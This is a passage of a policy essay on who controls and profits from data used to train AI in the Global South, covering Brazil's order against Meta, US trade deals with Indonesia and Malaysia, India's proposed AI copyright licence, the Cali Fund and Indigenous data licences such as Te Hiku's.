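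A new Meta privacy policy that took effect in Brazil on 26 June 2024 allowed the company to train generative AI on users' public content. The national data protection authority, the ANPD, opened an inspection on its own initiative and on 2 July ordered Meta to stop immediately, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*. Digital Watch's *Brazil halts Meta's new privacy policy for AI training* notes that the order also protected people who did not use Meta's products. Such people can appear in users' photographs without ever having accepted Meta's terms.

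CDO Magazine's *Brazil Bans Meta from Processing User Data for AI Training* quotes the ANPD's objections that Meta lacked an adequate legal basis, told users too little, limited their rights and put children at risk. Human Rights Watch had just found identifiable photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, a large dataset for training image models. Meta replied that its policy complied with Brazilian law and that users could opt out. The ANPD thought Meta had made opting out needlessly hard, according to The Paypers' *Brazil orders Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilian personal data*.

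The penalty for disobeying was 50,000 reais (about $8,800) a day, according to The Express Tribune's *Brazil orders Meta to stop using user data to train AI* (2024). Meta, which had about $160 billion in advertising revenue in 2024, earned that much in less than two seconds. The fine can hardly explain why Meta complied. Access to its more than 102 million active users in Brazil and the larger penalties available under Brazilian law probably mattered more. A regulator in Malawi issuing the same order would have had much less leverage.

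Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider its order. On 10 July the authority upheld the order but gave Meta more time to prove compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. Notebookcheck reported that Meta also switched off the generative AI features it already offered in Brazil while it held talks with the ANPD, so Brazilian users lost access to them during the dispute.

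The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after just over eight weeks. In return, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan*, Meta had to notify Facebook and Instagram users about the training, explain it more precisely in its privacy notice, and tell people about their right to object. The ANPD kept its ban on training with data from children and teenagers.

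These terms are a real improvement, but Meta kept what was more valuable, a default that lets it train on users' posts unless they object. If 5% of 102 million users ever change the setting, Meta can use the posts of about 97 million people, compared with about 5 million if the same share had to agree first. The settlement also gave Brazilians no payment and Brazilian researchers no access to the data.

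Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil that October. In May 2025, after a pause that the Irish regulator had requested, it also began training on Europeans' public posts, on similar terms. Brazil therefore got about as much from Meta as the European Union did, which is evidence against the idea that Southern governments are powerless. In January 2025 the ANPD went further against World, the iris-scanning project, and barred it from paying Brazilians for their scans because money might distort their consent. The ban protected people's control over their data by stopping them from selling it, a trade-off that people tend to overlook when they describe data collection as dispossession.

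Brazil's order against Meta concerned how the company used posts, so it would have been just as useful if every post had been stored on a server in São Paulo. Enforcement therefore addresses the problem of control better than localisation does. However, it does not reduce technological dependence, and Brazilians kept using Facebook and Instagram while the order was in force.

### What Indonesia and Malaysia signed

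American trade policy pushes in the opposite direction. The second Trump administration has concluded ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, nearly all with countries in the Global South, which accepted American demands in exchange for lower tariffs. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a comparison by a lobby group for American technology companies, shows that eight of the ten contain a promise to allow data transfers for business. Five commit the partner to recognise American data protection as adequate, or to try to do so.

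The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (White House, 2025), signed in October 2025, obliges Malaysia to ensure data transfers "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections, for the conduct of business". Indonesia signed its own agreement with the United States on 19 February 2026. The main text, *Indonesia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (World Trade Institute, 2026), has almost the same clause and does not define "trusted borders". An annex, also published by the World Trade Institute, goes further and requires Indonesia to recognise the United States as providing "adequate data protection under Indonesia's law".

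| Could the government still... | Indonesia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| treat American data protection as inadequate? | No | Yes, since it must allow transfers only "with appropriate protections" |
| require companies to process data inside the country? | No, if its regulators have immediate and complete access to data held abroad | No specific ban |
| demand source code as a condition of doing business? | No, except in government procurement; regulators may ask for it in specific investigations | No, with further exceptions, for example for critical infrastructure |
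| make American platforms pay for local news or into a local fund? | Not for news | Not into its domestic fund |
| tax digital services? | Yes, if the tax does not discriminate against American companies | Same |
| sign a digital trade deal that endangers "essential U.S. interests"? | Yes, after communicating with Washington | Yes, after consulting Washington |

The entry on Malaysia's domestic fund comes from the US Trade Representative's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Every obligation in the digital section of the Indonesian agreement falls on Indonesia, while in the Malaysian agreement's digital section only the ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions applies to both sides.

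The adequacy clause is the oddest of these because Indonesia promised, in a trade negotiation, to recognise US data protection as adequate before it had the regulator that would normally investigate this. Under Indonesia's 2022 data protection law, a company may send personal data to a country that protects it at least as well as Indonesia does. Otherwise the company needs binding safeguards or the person's consent. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the EU accepts its protection only for companies that sign up to a special set of rules, whereas Indonesia's promise covered the whole country. As late as September 2026, Juwita (2026), in *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows*, reported that enforcement of the law's new regulation was still waiting for the president to approve the data protection authority.

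Some of the alarm in Indonesia was about the government handing population data to Washington. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, told lawmakers in May that this would not happen, according to Oktafian (2026), in *Communications Ministry denies sharing citizens' data with US*. Her statement is consistent with the clause, which covers transfers of personal data in general and does not require the state to hand over its records. But a bank or an online shop could move its customers' records to the United States with fewer checks. *Between Trade and Trust*, Rianto's policy brief for a regional research institute, proposes pausing the recognition and relying on binding contracts between companies for now. This seems sensible, because data could still flow and Indonesian customers would have a specific promise to enforce.

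Neither agreement appears to be in force. In October 2026, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called Indonesia's agreement "proposed". Malaysia never ratified its agreement, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president had no power to impose the tariffs on which the deals were based. Malaysia's trade minister declared the agreement "null and void" in March, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*, but RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) notes that neither government had given formal notice to end it. By November, as Malaysia prepared to contest new American tariffs, it was still demanding to keep the advantage of having been among the first to sign, according to Malaysiakini's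 *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026).

### The case for letting data flow

CCIA, which lobbies for American technology companies, regards localisation laws as often protectionist, favouring local competitors in the name of "digital sovereignty". CCIA has an interest in opposing these laws, but the economic argument against them doesn't depend on who makes it. Cloud services are cheap partly because companies serve many countries from the same data centres. If a law requires a local facility with fixed costs of $2 million a year, a service with 20 million users in the country pays 10 cents per user each year, while one with 100,000 users pays $20. India can expect companies to build under such a rule, but they might leave a smaller market such as Malawi.

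The consultancy Leviathan Security Group calculated in 2015 that data localisation would make companies in some countries pay 30% to 60% more for computing. Matthias Bauer and colleagues at the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, estimated in 2014 that data regulations would reduce GDP by 0.1% in India, 0.5% in Indonesia and 1.7% in Vietnam. Their economic model covered a package of rules, including privacy requirements, so the GDP estimates overstate the cost of localisation alone.

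A 2025 study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization is more useful because it modelled both extremes. It estimated that world GDP would fall by 4.5% if every country fully restricted data flows, though no government proposes this, so the figure is not a forecast. GDP would also fall, by nearly 1%, if every country abolished its rules on data flows, because people would trust digital services less. Open flows combined with safeguards produced the best result.

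Small Southern exporters may have the most to lose from rules that require local data storage. A company in Lagos that sells payroll software to customers in Ghana, Kenya and Senegal can serve them all from one rented server. If all four countries required local storage, the company would need a server in each, a cost Google could bear far more easily. Malawi gets most of its web content from South Africa, so a strict rule in Malawi would first cut a link between two African countries. African governments seem aware of the problem, as the digital trade protocol they adopted in 2024 for their continental free trade area supports data transfers among members, with exceptions for public policy.

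### What the signatories gave up

A country can believe all of this and still object to the American agreements, because governments don't yet know which rules they will need for AI, and a treaty makes it harder to change policy later. Indonesia, for example, agreed not to make American platforms support its news organisations through "paid licenses, user data sharing, and profit-sharing models". Many people in Indonesia think this conflicts with a 2024 presidential regulation on platforms' responsibility for quality journalism, according to The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026).

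If an established platform is hard to challenge because it alone learns from its users, the obvious remedy is to make it share some of what it learns. Indonesia has promised not to require such "user data sharing" for the benefit of its newspapers. The clause would still let it require sharing for the benefit of others, such as a local search company, provided the measure did not discriminate against American services.

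Indonesia's weak bargaining position came from its trade in goods rather than data. It exported $31 billion worth of goods to the United States in 2025, according to Antara News. Trump announced a 32% tariff in April 2025, and the agreed rate was 19%. If the tariff had applied to every export, the difference would have been about $4 billion a year. An Indonesian negotiator could reasonably have thought that a clause on data transfers was a small concession in return. However, The Jakarta Post's *Data protection at stake in the Indonesia-US trade agreement* (2026) reports that one Indonesian think tank called the agreement a new form of economic exploitation.

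The United States also negotiated with each of the ten governments separately, so each had less bargaining power than they would have had together, as when ten countries sell their data separately to one firm. Indonesia had kept open the possibility of charging customs duties on digital products, and had created tariff lines for "intangible products" for this purpose. In the agreement, it promised to delete them and to support a permanent worldwide ban on such duties. Indonesia seems to have changed its position because of the tariff threat, as no other reason is apparent.

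Malaysia must consult Washington about new digital trade agreements. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, the trade minister when the agreement was signed, defended this duty by saying that Malaysia did not need American approval (Malay Mail, 2025). He was right about the wording of that article. But under another article, the United States may end the agreement and restore its original tariff if Malaysia makes a trade deal with a third country that endangers essential American interests, so Malaysia has a reason to take American objections seriously when it consults.

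The same terms make the agreements easier to leave than most treaties. Indonesia can withdraw with 30 days' notice and Malaysia with 180. Both would then be legally free to localise data, but that choice would now be expensive, much like a bank's choice to leave its cloud provider.

The United States itself retains the power to restrict data flows. Since April 2025, it has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia and four other countries on national security grounds. These restrictions may well be justified, but they mean that the underlying disagreement is about who may decide which countries to trust with data.

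### Surveillance and foreign-owned data centres

Human rights groups often oppose localisation because it brings data within easy reach of the local police. The legal scholars Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê made this argument in 2015. In 2018, for example, Apple complied with Chinese law by moving Chinese customers' iCloud accounts, along with the encryption keys, to data centres in China operated by a state-owned company. Chinese officials no longer need the help of an American court to obtain data from those accounts.

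The objection is most serious where courts are weak. It also follows from Ricaurte's own argument that Southern governments can colonise their own populations, since a law that keeps records in the country gives such a government more data to use. Kenya's High Court could strike down the health-data agreement with the United States because the executive had not consulted the public. In a country without independent judges, data "sovereignty" would mostly mean more power for the interior ministry.

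Data kept abroad is still exposed to some governments. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures showed that American intelligence had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. In response, her government proposed requiring internet companies to store Brazilians' data in Brazil, but Brazil's Congress dropped the idea the next year. Under present law, the requirement would not have kept American authorities out, because the CLOUD Act, which the United States passed in 2018, allows them to demand data that American companies store in other countries.

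Storing data locally in a foreign-owned data centre can expose it to both the local government and the government of the owner's country. If an American company stores an Indonesian journalist's messages in Jakarta, the Indonesian police can seize the server and an American court can order the company to hand over a copy. Encryption protects the messages if only the journalist holds the key, but then the server's location hardly matters.

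Local ownership solves part of the problem and may create others. In June 2024 criminals encrypted the contents of a national data centre in Surabaya, Indonesia, and demanded $8 million. The attack disrupted more than 200 government bodies, many of which had no backup. For a time, the government couldn't use records that it controlled and stored within the country.

A better reason for localisation is that regulators sometimes need data quickly, for example when a bank is failing. The Indonesian agreement deals with this reasonably well, because the ban on requiring local processing applies only if the authorities have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to the information abroad. An Indonesian regulator would still depend on the foreign company to provide that access in a crisis.

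### Global rules

Bilateral deals matter so much partly because there are no global rules on data flows. More than 80 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) finished a text on electronic commerce in July 2024, after five years of negotiations, but it leaves out the most contested subjects, including free data flows and localisation. The United States had withdrawn its proposals on those subjects in October 2023, when the Biden administration wanted more freedom to regulate technology companies at home. Neither the United States nor Indonesia endorsed the final text. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, and India and South Africa were among the members that objected when its supporters asked for this in early 2025.

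Indonesia withheld its support from a multilateral text that contained no free-flow rule, then accepted such a rule from the United States less than two years later. This is some of the best evidence that the negotiating forum affects the outcome. In a large organisation that works by consensus, a Southern government can refuse alongside others.

UNCTAD has long wanted the United Nations to take charge of international data governance. In 2021 it said the international debate was at an impasse and suggested a new body, with developing countries fully involved. The Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that UN members adopted in September 2024, led only to a working group under the Commission on Science and Technology for Development. Governments hold half of the group's 54 seats, and companies, civil society, academics, technical experts and international organisations share the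 rest. Its remit includes principles for data governance, cross-border flows and ways of sharing the benefits of data. The compact calls for the group to report to the General Assembly by the 81st session, which runs until September 2027.

Southern governments have more say in multilateral talks than in bilateral negotiations with Washington, but a ministry without the staff to prepare for meetings can make only limited use of its seat. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that Western governments and companies dominate AI rule-making, and that poorer countries often end up adapting European regulatory models that suit them badly. They see the African Union's 2024 AI strategy as a sign of change. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the strategy lists environmental harm and the loss of African knowledge among its main risks, but it is not binding.

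The working group can't bind anyone either. If it recommended that governments make platforms share user data with local news organisations, Kenya could follow the advice, but Indonesia could not do so without breaking its agreement with the United States, once that agreement takes effect.

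## Payment, licences and community control of training data

Wherever data is stored, somebody has to decide the terms on which companies may train AI models on it. Some reformers want companies to pay for training data, with the money going either to the individuals who produce it or into a common fund. Others want the communities the data comes from to decide who may use it and for what. Payment would redistribute some of the wealth that Ricaurte complains about, while community control would restore some of what she thinks people have lost.

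### A wage for data

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that technology companies treat data as free and neglect users' role in creating it. They propose treating data, at least partly, as users' labour. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, a co-author of the article, make this case at greater length in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*.

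The economic argument for payment concerns monopsony, a market in which a few buyers hold most of the power and buy less to keep the price low. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, Lanier and Weyl apply this to the large platforms, which offer free services in exchange for data and so give users no reason to produce better data. The theory fits well for languages with little training data. A company can collect Hausa speakers' ordinary messages for free, but few people will record and correct Hausa speech for a foreign company unless it pays them.

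Lanier and Weyl want competition between platforms, laws that give users ownership of their data, and perhaps a "minimum data wage". They also propose data labour unions, which could certify the quality of members' data and call strikes. A strike would work only if the union could hold its members together and the company had to delete the data it already held.

Data labellers in the South already earn wages, though mostly low ones. Recognising data as labour gives its producers a claim to be paid, but it doesn't stop clients from moving the work to another poor country. The proposed union is therefore more valuable than this recognition, though harder to achieve across borders.

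### Ricaurte's objection

Ricaurte rejects this kind of payment in her 2019 article. She draws on the political philosopher Michael Sandel, who thinks that adjusting market conditions is not enough to deal with the commodification of public life. She adds that formal labour relations with the companies that hold people's data would complete the submission of human life to corporate interests. In her view, payment extends the market it should restrain and leaves less room for other ways of organising technology.

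Sandel makes two general arguments against markets, and both apply to training data. Poor people may sell because they need the money, which makes their consent doubtful, and selling some things changes what they mean. A $5 offer for recordings of a grandmother's stories will tempt a family in Lilongwe far more than one in Oslo. Once sold, the stories may seem more like merchandise than inheritance. Brazil's data protection authority barred World from paying for iris scans because of concerns about consent.

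Defenders of payment can reply that the market already exists. Companies sell advertising and subscriptions that depend on people's data, and refusing payment only keeps the price of that data at zero. Labour law also covers more than wages. Once societies recognised factory work as work, they banned children from doing it and limited its hours. A data union could similarly refuse to sell photographs of children at any price, a limit that unpaid users cannot impose on the market.

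This is a good answer to anyone who prefers the present arrangement, but Ricaurte objects to that arrangement because people who refuse to generate data face exclusion. A wage would make refusal more expensive, because households that had come to rely on the income would lose it. Payment would therefore need to come with a right to keep using a service without supplying training data, which would answer much of her objection.

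### India's single licence

Collective payment avoids the need to bargain with each person. A committee appointed by India's department for industry and internal trade proposed such a system in a working paper published on 8 December 2025. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls the proposal probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to arrange payment for the use of copyrighted works in AI.

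Under India's proposal, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and its owner could not refuse. In return, they would pay a fixed share of their global gross revenue once they had a commercial product, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk in *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). A new central body made up of copyright societies would collect the money and distribute it to owners who had registered their works. A separate committee would set the rates, which the courts could review, according to Business Standard's *India's Bold Proposal on AI & Copyright*.

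Charging a share of revenue suits small developers, since a start-up in Bengaluru with no sales would owe nothing. But basing the charge on global revenue would cause problems if many countries adopted it. One country could take 1% of a company's worldwide revenue without doing it much harm, but fifty countries charging the same rate would take half.

Most of the people Ricaurte has in mind would get nothing. Open Future objects that only copyright holders would receive money. Someone who rephrases a failed question to ChatGPT in Hindi supplies useful data but is unlikely to register the sentence as a work, and a traditional song usually has no owner to register it. Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, expects only large rightsholders such as music labels and major publishers to gain, and thinks individual artists would see no meaningful income. Some of the money might leave India, because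 the main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, generally requires countries to treat foreign authors like their own. Publishers in London and New York own a great deal of English text and could probably claim a share.

Scaria also points out that almost all of the 43 academic works cited in the paper are by authors outside India. India wants to lead the Global South on AI policy but was relying on foreign scholarship to design its own, which is a small example of academic dependency.

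Critics also object that the plan includes no right of refusal. SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026), a commentary on an Indian intellectual property blog, compares the plan with a Spanish draft and cites an ad hoc survey in which Spanish authors preferred not to license their works to AI developers at all. The survey suggests that some authors don't accept payment as a substitute for consent, but it probably attracted those who felt most strongly, so it can't show what most authors want.

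The proposal has since stalled. The government extended its consultation to 6 February 2026 (Storyboard18, *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6*, 2026). The committee had promised a second paper, on AI-generated works, within about two months of the first (Deccan Chronicle, *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*). In October 2026 that paper was still months overdue and the committee had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times (*Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026).

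An Indian court has weakened the legal case for requiring licences. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training on its articles, and on 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order an interim halt. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that the judge provisionally found OpenAI's training to be fair dealing, which Indian copyright law allows without permission. The judge also thought that nobody could afford to develop a language model if training required licences from many sources, and that an injunction would particularly hurt models being developed in India.

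The committee's plan would replace many licences with one, so the point about cost does not count against it. The finding on fair dealing is a more serious objection, because developers would not need to buy a licence if training needs no permission, though the finding is provisional and limited to ANI's case. Scaria, who had anticipated this objection, argues that the government may tax AI developers, but should then call the charge a tax and spend the money on everyone instead of paying it to copyright owners.

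### The Cali Fund

An international fund for genetic data already works much like the tax Scaria describes. Companies that develop drugs or crops once needed a physical sample of a plant or microbe, and treaties gave the country of origin a claim to some of the benefit. Now a company can download the organism's genetic sequence from a public database. The sequence is as easy to copy as training data, and it is hard to tell which of thousands of sequences led to a given product.

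The parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024 to set up the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. The fund is a form of benefit-sharing, in which those who profit from a resource have a duty to return part of the gain to its source. Companies contribute according to their size and industry, so nobody has to trace individual genetic sequences. The industries include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, and AI services that use genetic sequences. A company should pay if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.

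The indicative rate is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. A cosmetics company with $150 million in profit and $2 billion in revenue would pay $1.5 million under the profit formula or $2 million under the revenue formula. The choice of formula matters for AI because a developer that spends more than it earns would pay nothing under the profit formula. At least half of the fund should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

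Supporters hoped for as much as $1 billion a year. The first payment to become public, in 2025, was $1,000 from the start-up TierraViva AI. Governments had agreed only that companies "should" pay, and a company that pays while its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage. National laws could make payment compulsory, but the United States, home to many of the largest potential contributors, never joined the convention.

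The fund's design is still useful for AI because a company's duty to pay does not depend on proof that it used a particular person's data. Such proof is nearly impossible to obtain for a model trained on trillions of words. However, the fund lacks a government willing to demand payment.

### A levy on AI revenue

If governments applied the Cali rate of 0.1% of revenue to OpenAI and Anthropic, they would raise $100 million a year. The two companies' combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Divided equally among the roughly 6.8 billion people of the Global South, the levy would come to about 1.5 cents each. Malawi, with some 22 million people, would get a little over $300,000.

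Even at a higher rate, the payments would be too small to serve as an income. At 5%, each person would receive about 74 cents a year. If the two companies paid out all their revenue, each person would receive less than $15. Adding Google, Microsoft and the Chinese developers would increase the total, but the Cali rate would still yield only cents per person.

The $100 million looks more useful as a single fund. If a good collection of speech recordings cost $1 million per language, the levy could pay for a hundred languages a year. It could also pay for Southern universities to rent compute and hire people who can use it. But it is too small to end dependence on foreign hardware, since the equipment for xAI's Colossus supercomputer alone cost more than $7 billion, or more than 70 years of the levy.

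What recipients build with the money will mostly determine whether payment reduces their dependence. A cash transfer would leave the chips, the models and the decisions about them where they are now. It could also deepen dependence, because a government that receives a share of OpenAI's revenue has a reason to want OpenAI to sell more. Financing schools from an AI levy would fit Dos Santos's definition of dependence quite well, because school budgets would then depend on the growth of foreign AI companies.

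### Community control

Indigenous data sovereignty starts from authority over data rather than its price. The definition that Roberts and Montoya quote covers data about a people's members, knowledge systems, customs and territories. This is very broad and would include a satellite photograph of a forest in a people's territory. An international network of Indigenous data specialists turned the idea into the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

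For example, a university might want 500 hours of recordings in an Indigenous language to train a speech recogniser. Collective benefit means that the speakers should get something they can use, such as a transcription tool. Authority to control means that a body representing them decides whether the university gets the recordings. Responsibility requires the university to explain how it uses the recordings and to help local people learn to do such work themselves. Ethics requires everyone to consider possible harm throughout the life of the data, including harm from uses that nobody has planned yet.

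Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has gone furthest in putting such ideas into practice. (New Zealand is a rich country, but the Māori were themselves colonised.) In 2018 Te Hiku ran a competition in which some 2,500 people recorded about 310 hours of speech in ten days by reading phrases in te reo Māori, the Māori language. It used the recordings to train its own speech recogniser, which by 2024 transcribed te reo with about 92% accuracy.

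Lionbridge, an American data company, reportedly offered $45 an hour for Māori speech. If that rate had applied to finished recordings, the whole collection would have sold for about $14,000, or less than $6 per contributor. Te Hiku refused to sell. It wrote a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which it looks after the recordings on behalf of the people they came from. Anyone who wants to use them must ask, and the use should benefit Māori.

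Two African licences are designed to make data easier to obtain while still charging those who can afford it. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, came out of work led by the Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria. Its terms are easier for users in Africa and other developing countries than for users in rich ones. The Esethu licence comes from a group around Lelapa AI, a South African company, which first applied it to a set of isiXhosa recordings. African organisations can use the data freely, while commercial users from elsewhere pay, and their payments help fund further data collection.

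| | Who may use the data | Who pays | Who enforces the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | Those whom the people concerned authorise | No fixed rule, but the people must share in the benefit | Nobody directly, though funders and archives can insist on them |
| Te Hiku's licence | Those with Te Hiku's permission | Depends on the agreement | Te Hiku, mostly by controlling access |
| NOODL | Anyone who accepts the terms for their group of countries | Users in rich countries, in money or in kind | Whoever released the dataset |
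| Esethu | African organisations freely, others on conditions | Commercial users from outside Africa | The organisation that manages the dataset |

In all four arrangements, people from the source community can help decide the terms. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, want affected people to be "rights-holders and standards-setters" in the digital economy. India's proposal and the Cali Fund would at best make them recipients of payments.

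### Enforcement abroad

A licence grants permission, so it binds only those who need permission. If a court in California or Delhi decides that copyright law already allows AI training, a developer training a model there can ignore the copyright terms of any of these licences. The Delhi ruling went against a news agency, but the same reasoning could apply to a village's recordings. A developer that clicked to accept the terms before downloading might still be bound by contract, but one that found a copy elsewhere on the web probably would not be.

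Te Hiku's recordings are therefore the best protected of the four, mainly because Te Hiku decides who gets a copy. But that control covers only its own collection. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, and its paper lists 1,381 of those hours as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded. The real figure may be much lower, because OpenAI used software to identify the languages and found that most of the audio labelled Welsh was English. Members of Te Hiku objected publicly that nobody had asked Māori, but they had no licence to enforce, because OpenAI didn't need their recordings.

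NOODL and Esethu are more exposed to misuse because they are meant to make data widely available. If an American company trained a commercial product on an Esethu dataset without paying, Lelapa AI would have to discover and prove it, then hire lawyers in the United States, possibly for more than the fee it was owed. The company could also avoid the fee by setting up a subsidiary in Nairobi, or by downloading the weights of a model that a Kenyan university had trained on the data and published. A licence can forbid each of these moves, but enforcing it still depends on someone noticing them.

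The CARE principles are not binding on their own. They work best on universities, which need grants and access to communities for their next project. A company that needs neither has little to lose by ignoring them. Governments can also apply pressure, because they buy a lot of software. A health ministry could refuse to buy any speech recogniser whose maker can't show that it had permission for the local recordings. The ministry can enforce that rule at home without suing a foreign company.

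### Openness and its price

Researchers have spent decades persuading each other to share data, and many follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Roberts and Montoya object that these principles don't account for where data comes from or the unequal power of those who share it, but they think researchers can follow both FAIR and CARE. For example, an archive could publish a description of its recordings so that anyone can find out they exist, while a community board decides who may listen to them.

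That compromise works better for an archive than for AI developers, who combine thousands of datasets. A developer can't apply to a thousand boards, so it will use the open data and leave out the rest. This also hurts the speakers, because a model that wasn't trained on their language can't help them with a pension form. Te Hiku avoided this by building its own tool, but most communities lack its engineers and money.

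NOODL and Esethu reduce the problem by leaving the data free for nearby users, but they treat people differently according to where they are. Common definitions of "open" forbid this, so many open-data advocates would not call either licence open. It can also be unfair, since a Nigerian student in Toronto may face stricter terms than a rich bank in Johannesburg. The tiers still seem reasonable on the whole, because equal access gives most to those who already have the compute to exploit the data, and a few years of free access might at least let a local company get started.

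### Who decides for the speakers?

The broadcaster Te Hiku belongs to several *iwi*, or tribes, of the far north, which already have ways of choosing and removing representatives. That gives it a stronger mandate than most organisations that collect data. But people all over New Zealand speak te reo Māori, and a speaker from the South Island has no vote on what Te Hiku permits.

Community control is harder when a language has millions of speakers and no single organisation represents them. The CARE principles require a legitimate authority, but they can't create one. More than eight million South Africans speak isiXhosa as their first language, and they haven't chosen Lelapa AI to represent them. Some would probably be glad for OpenAI to use the recordings for free if that improved ChatGPT's isiXhosa. Under NOODL, the decision belongs to whoever releases the dataset, which may be a university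 whose staff don't speak the language at home.

Governments are the obvious candidates to collect royalties or license recordings on the speakers' behalf, but often bad ones, given what González Casanova called internal colonialism. If a state did this without asking the speakers, the foreign developer would have permission but the speakers would still have no say. The Cali Fund's rule that at least half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities partly addresses this, although somebody still has to decide which organisations receive it.

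A more practical test of a steward may be what contributors can do if they disagree with it. A steward has a decent claim to act for contributors if it lets them withdraw their recordings, publishes its contracts and can be voted out by its members, even if it does not speak for everyone who knows the language. Withdrawing a recording would not change a model already trained on it, but would keep it out of the next one.

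### Disclosure

Nearly all of these remedies require outsiders to know what data a model was trained on. A data union can't tell whether a company has respected a strike without checking the training data, and Lelapa AI can't bill a user it doesn't know about. A levy on revenue is the exception, because tax officials need only the accounts. But distributing the money according to use would still require knowing whose data the companies had used.

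India's committee may have only partly addressed the disclosure of training data. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk lists a disclosure form for training data as part of the proposal, while Business Standard reports that the proposal rejects dataset disclosure. Both could be right if the form asks for a summary of sources rather than a list of works. A summary would be enough to split royalties between, say, music and news, but a singer in Chennai could not learn from it whether a developer had used her songs.

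European law has the same weakness. Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. On the official template, large developers list the 10% of web domains from which they copied the most content. A radio station's archive in a small language would almost never appear on that list, although it might make up most of the model's training data in that language. California has required summaries since January 2026, but they can be very general.

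A better rule would require developers to report the amount of data they use by language and country, and to answer queries about named datasets. Te Hiku could then ask whether its recordings were used to train a model, without the developer having to publish the rest of its data. A developer's choice of data is to some extent a trade secret, and developers will object on those grounds, but a regulator could check the answers in confidence. Until there is such a rule, communities can add invented entries to their datasets, as mapmakers once drew streets that didn't exist to catch copyists. If a model can complete a proverb invented for one isiXhosa dataset, that is evidence that the developer used the dataset.
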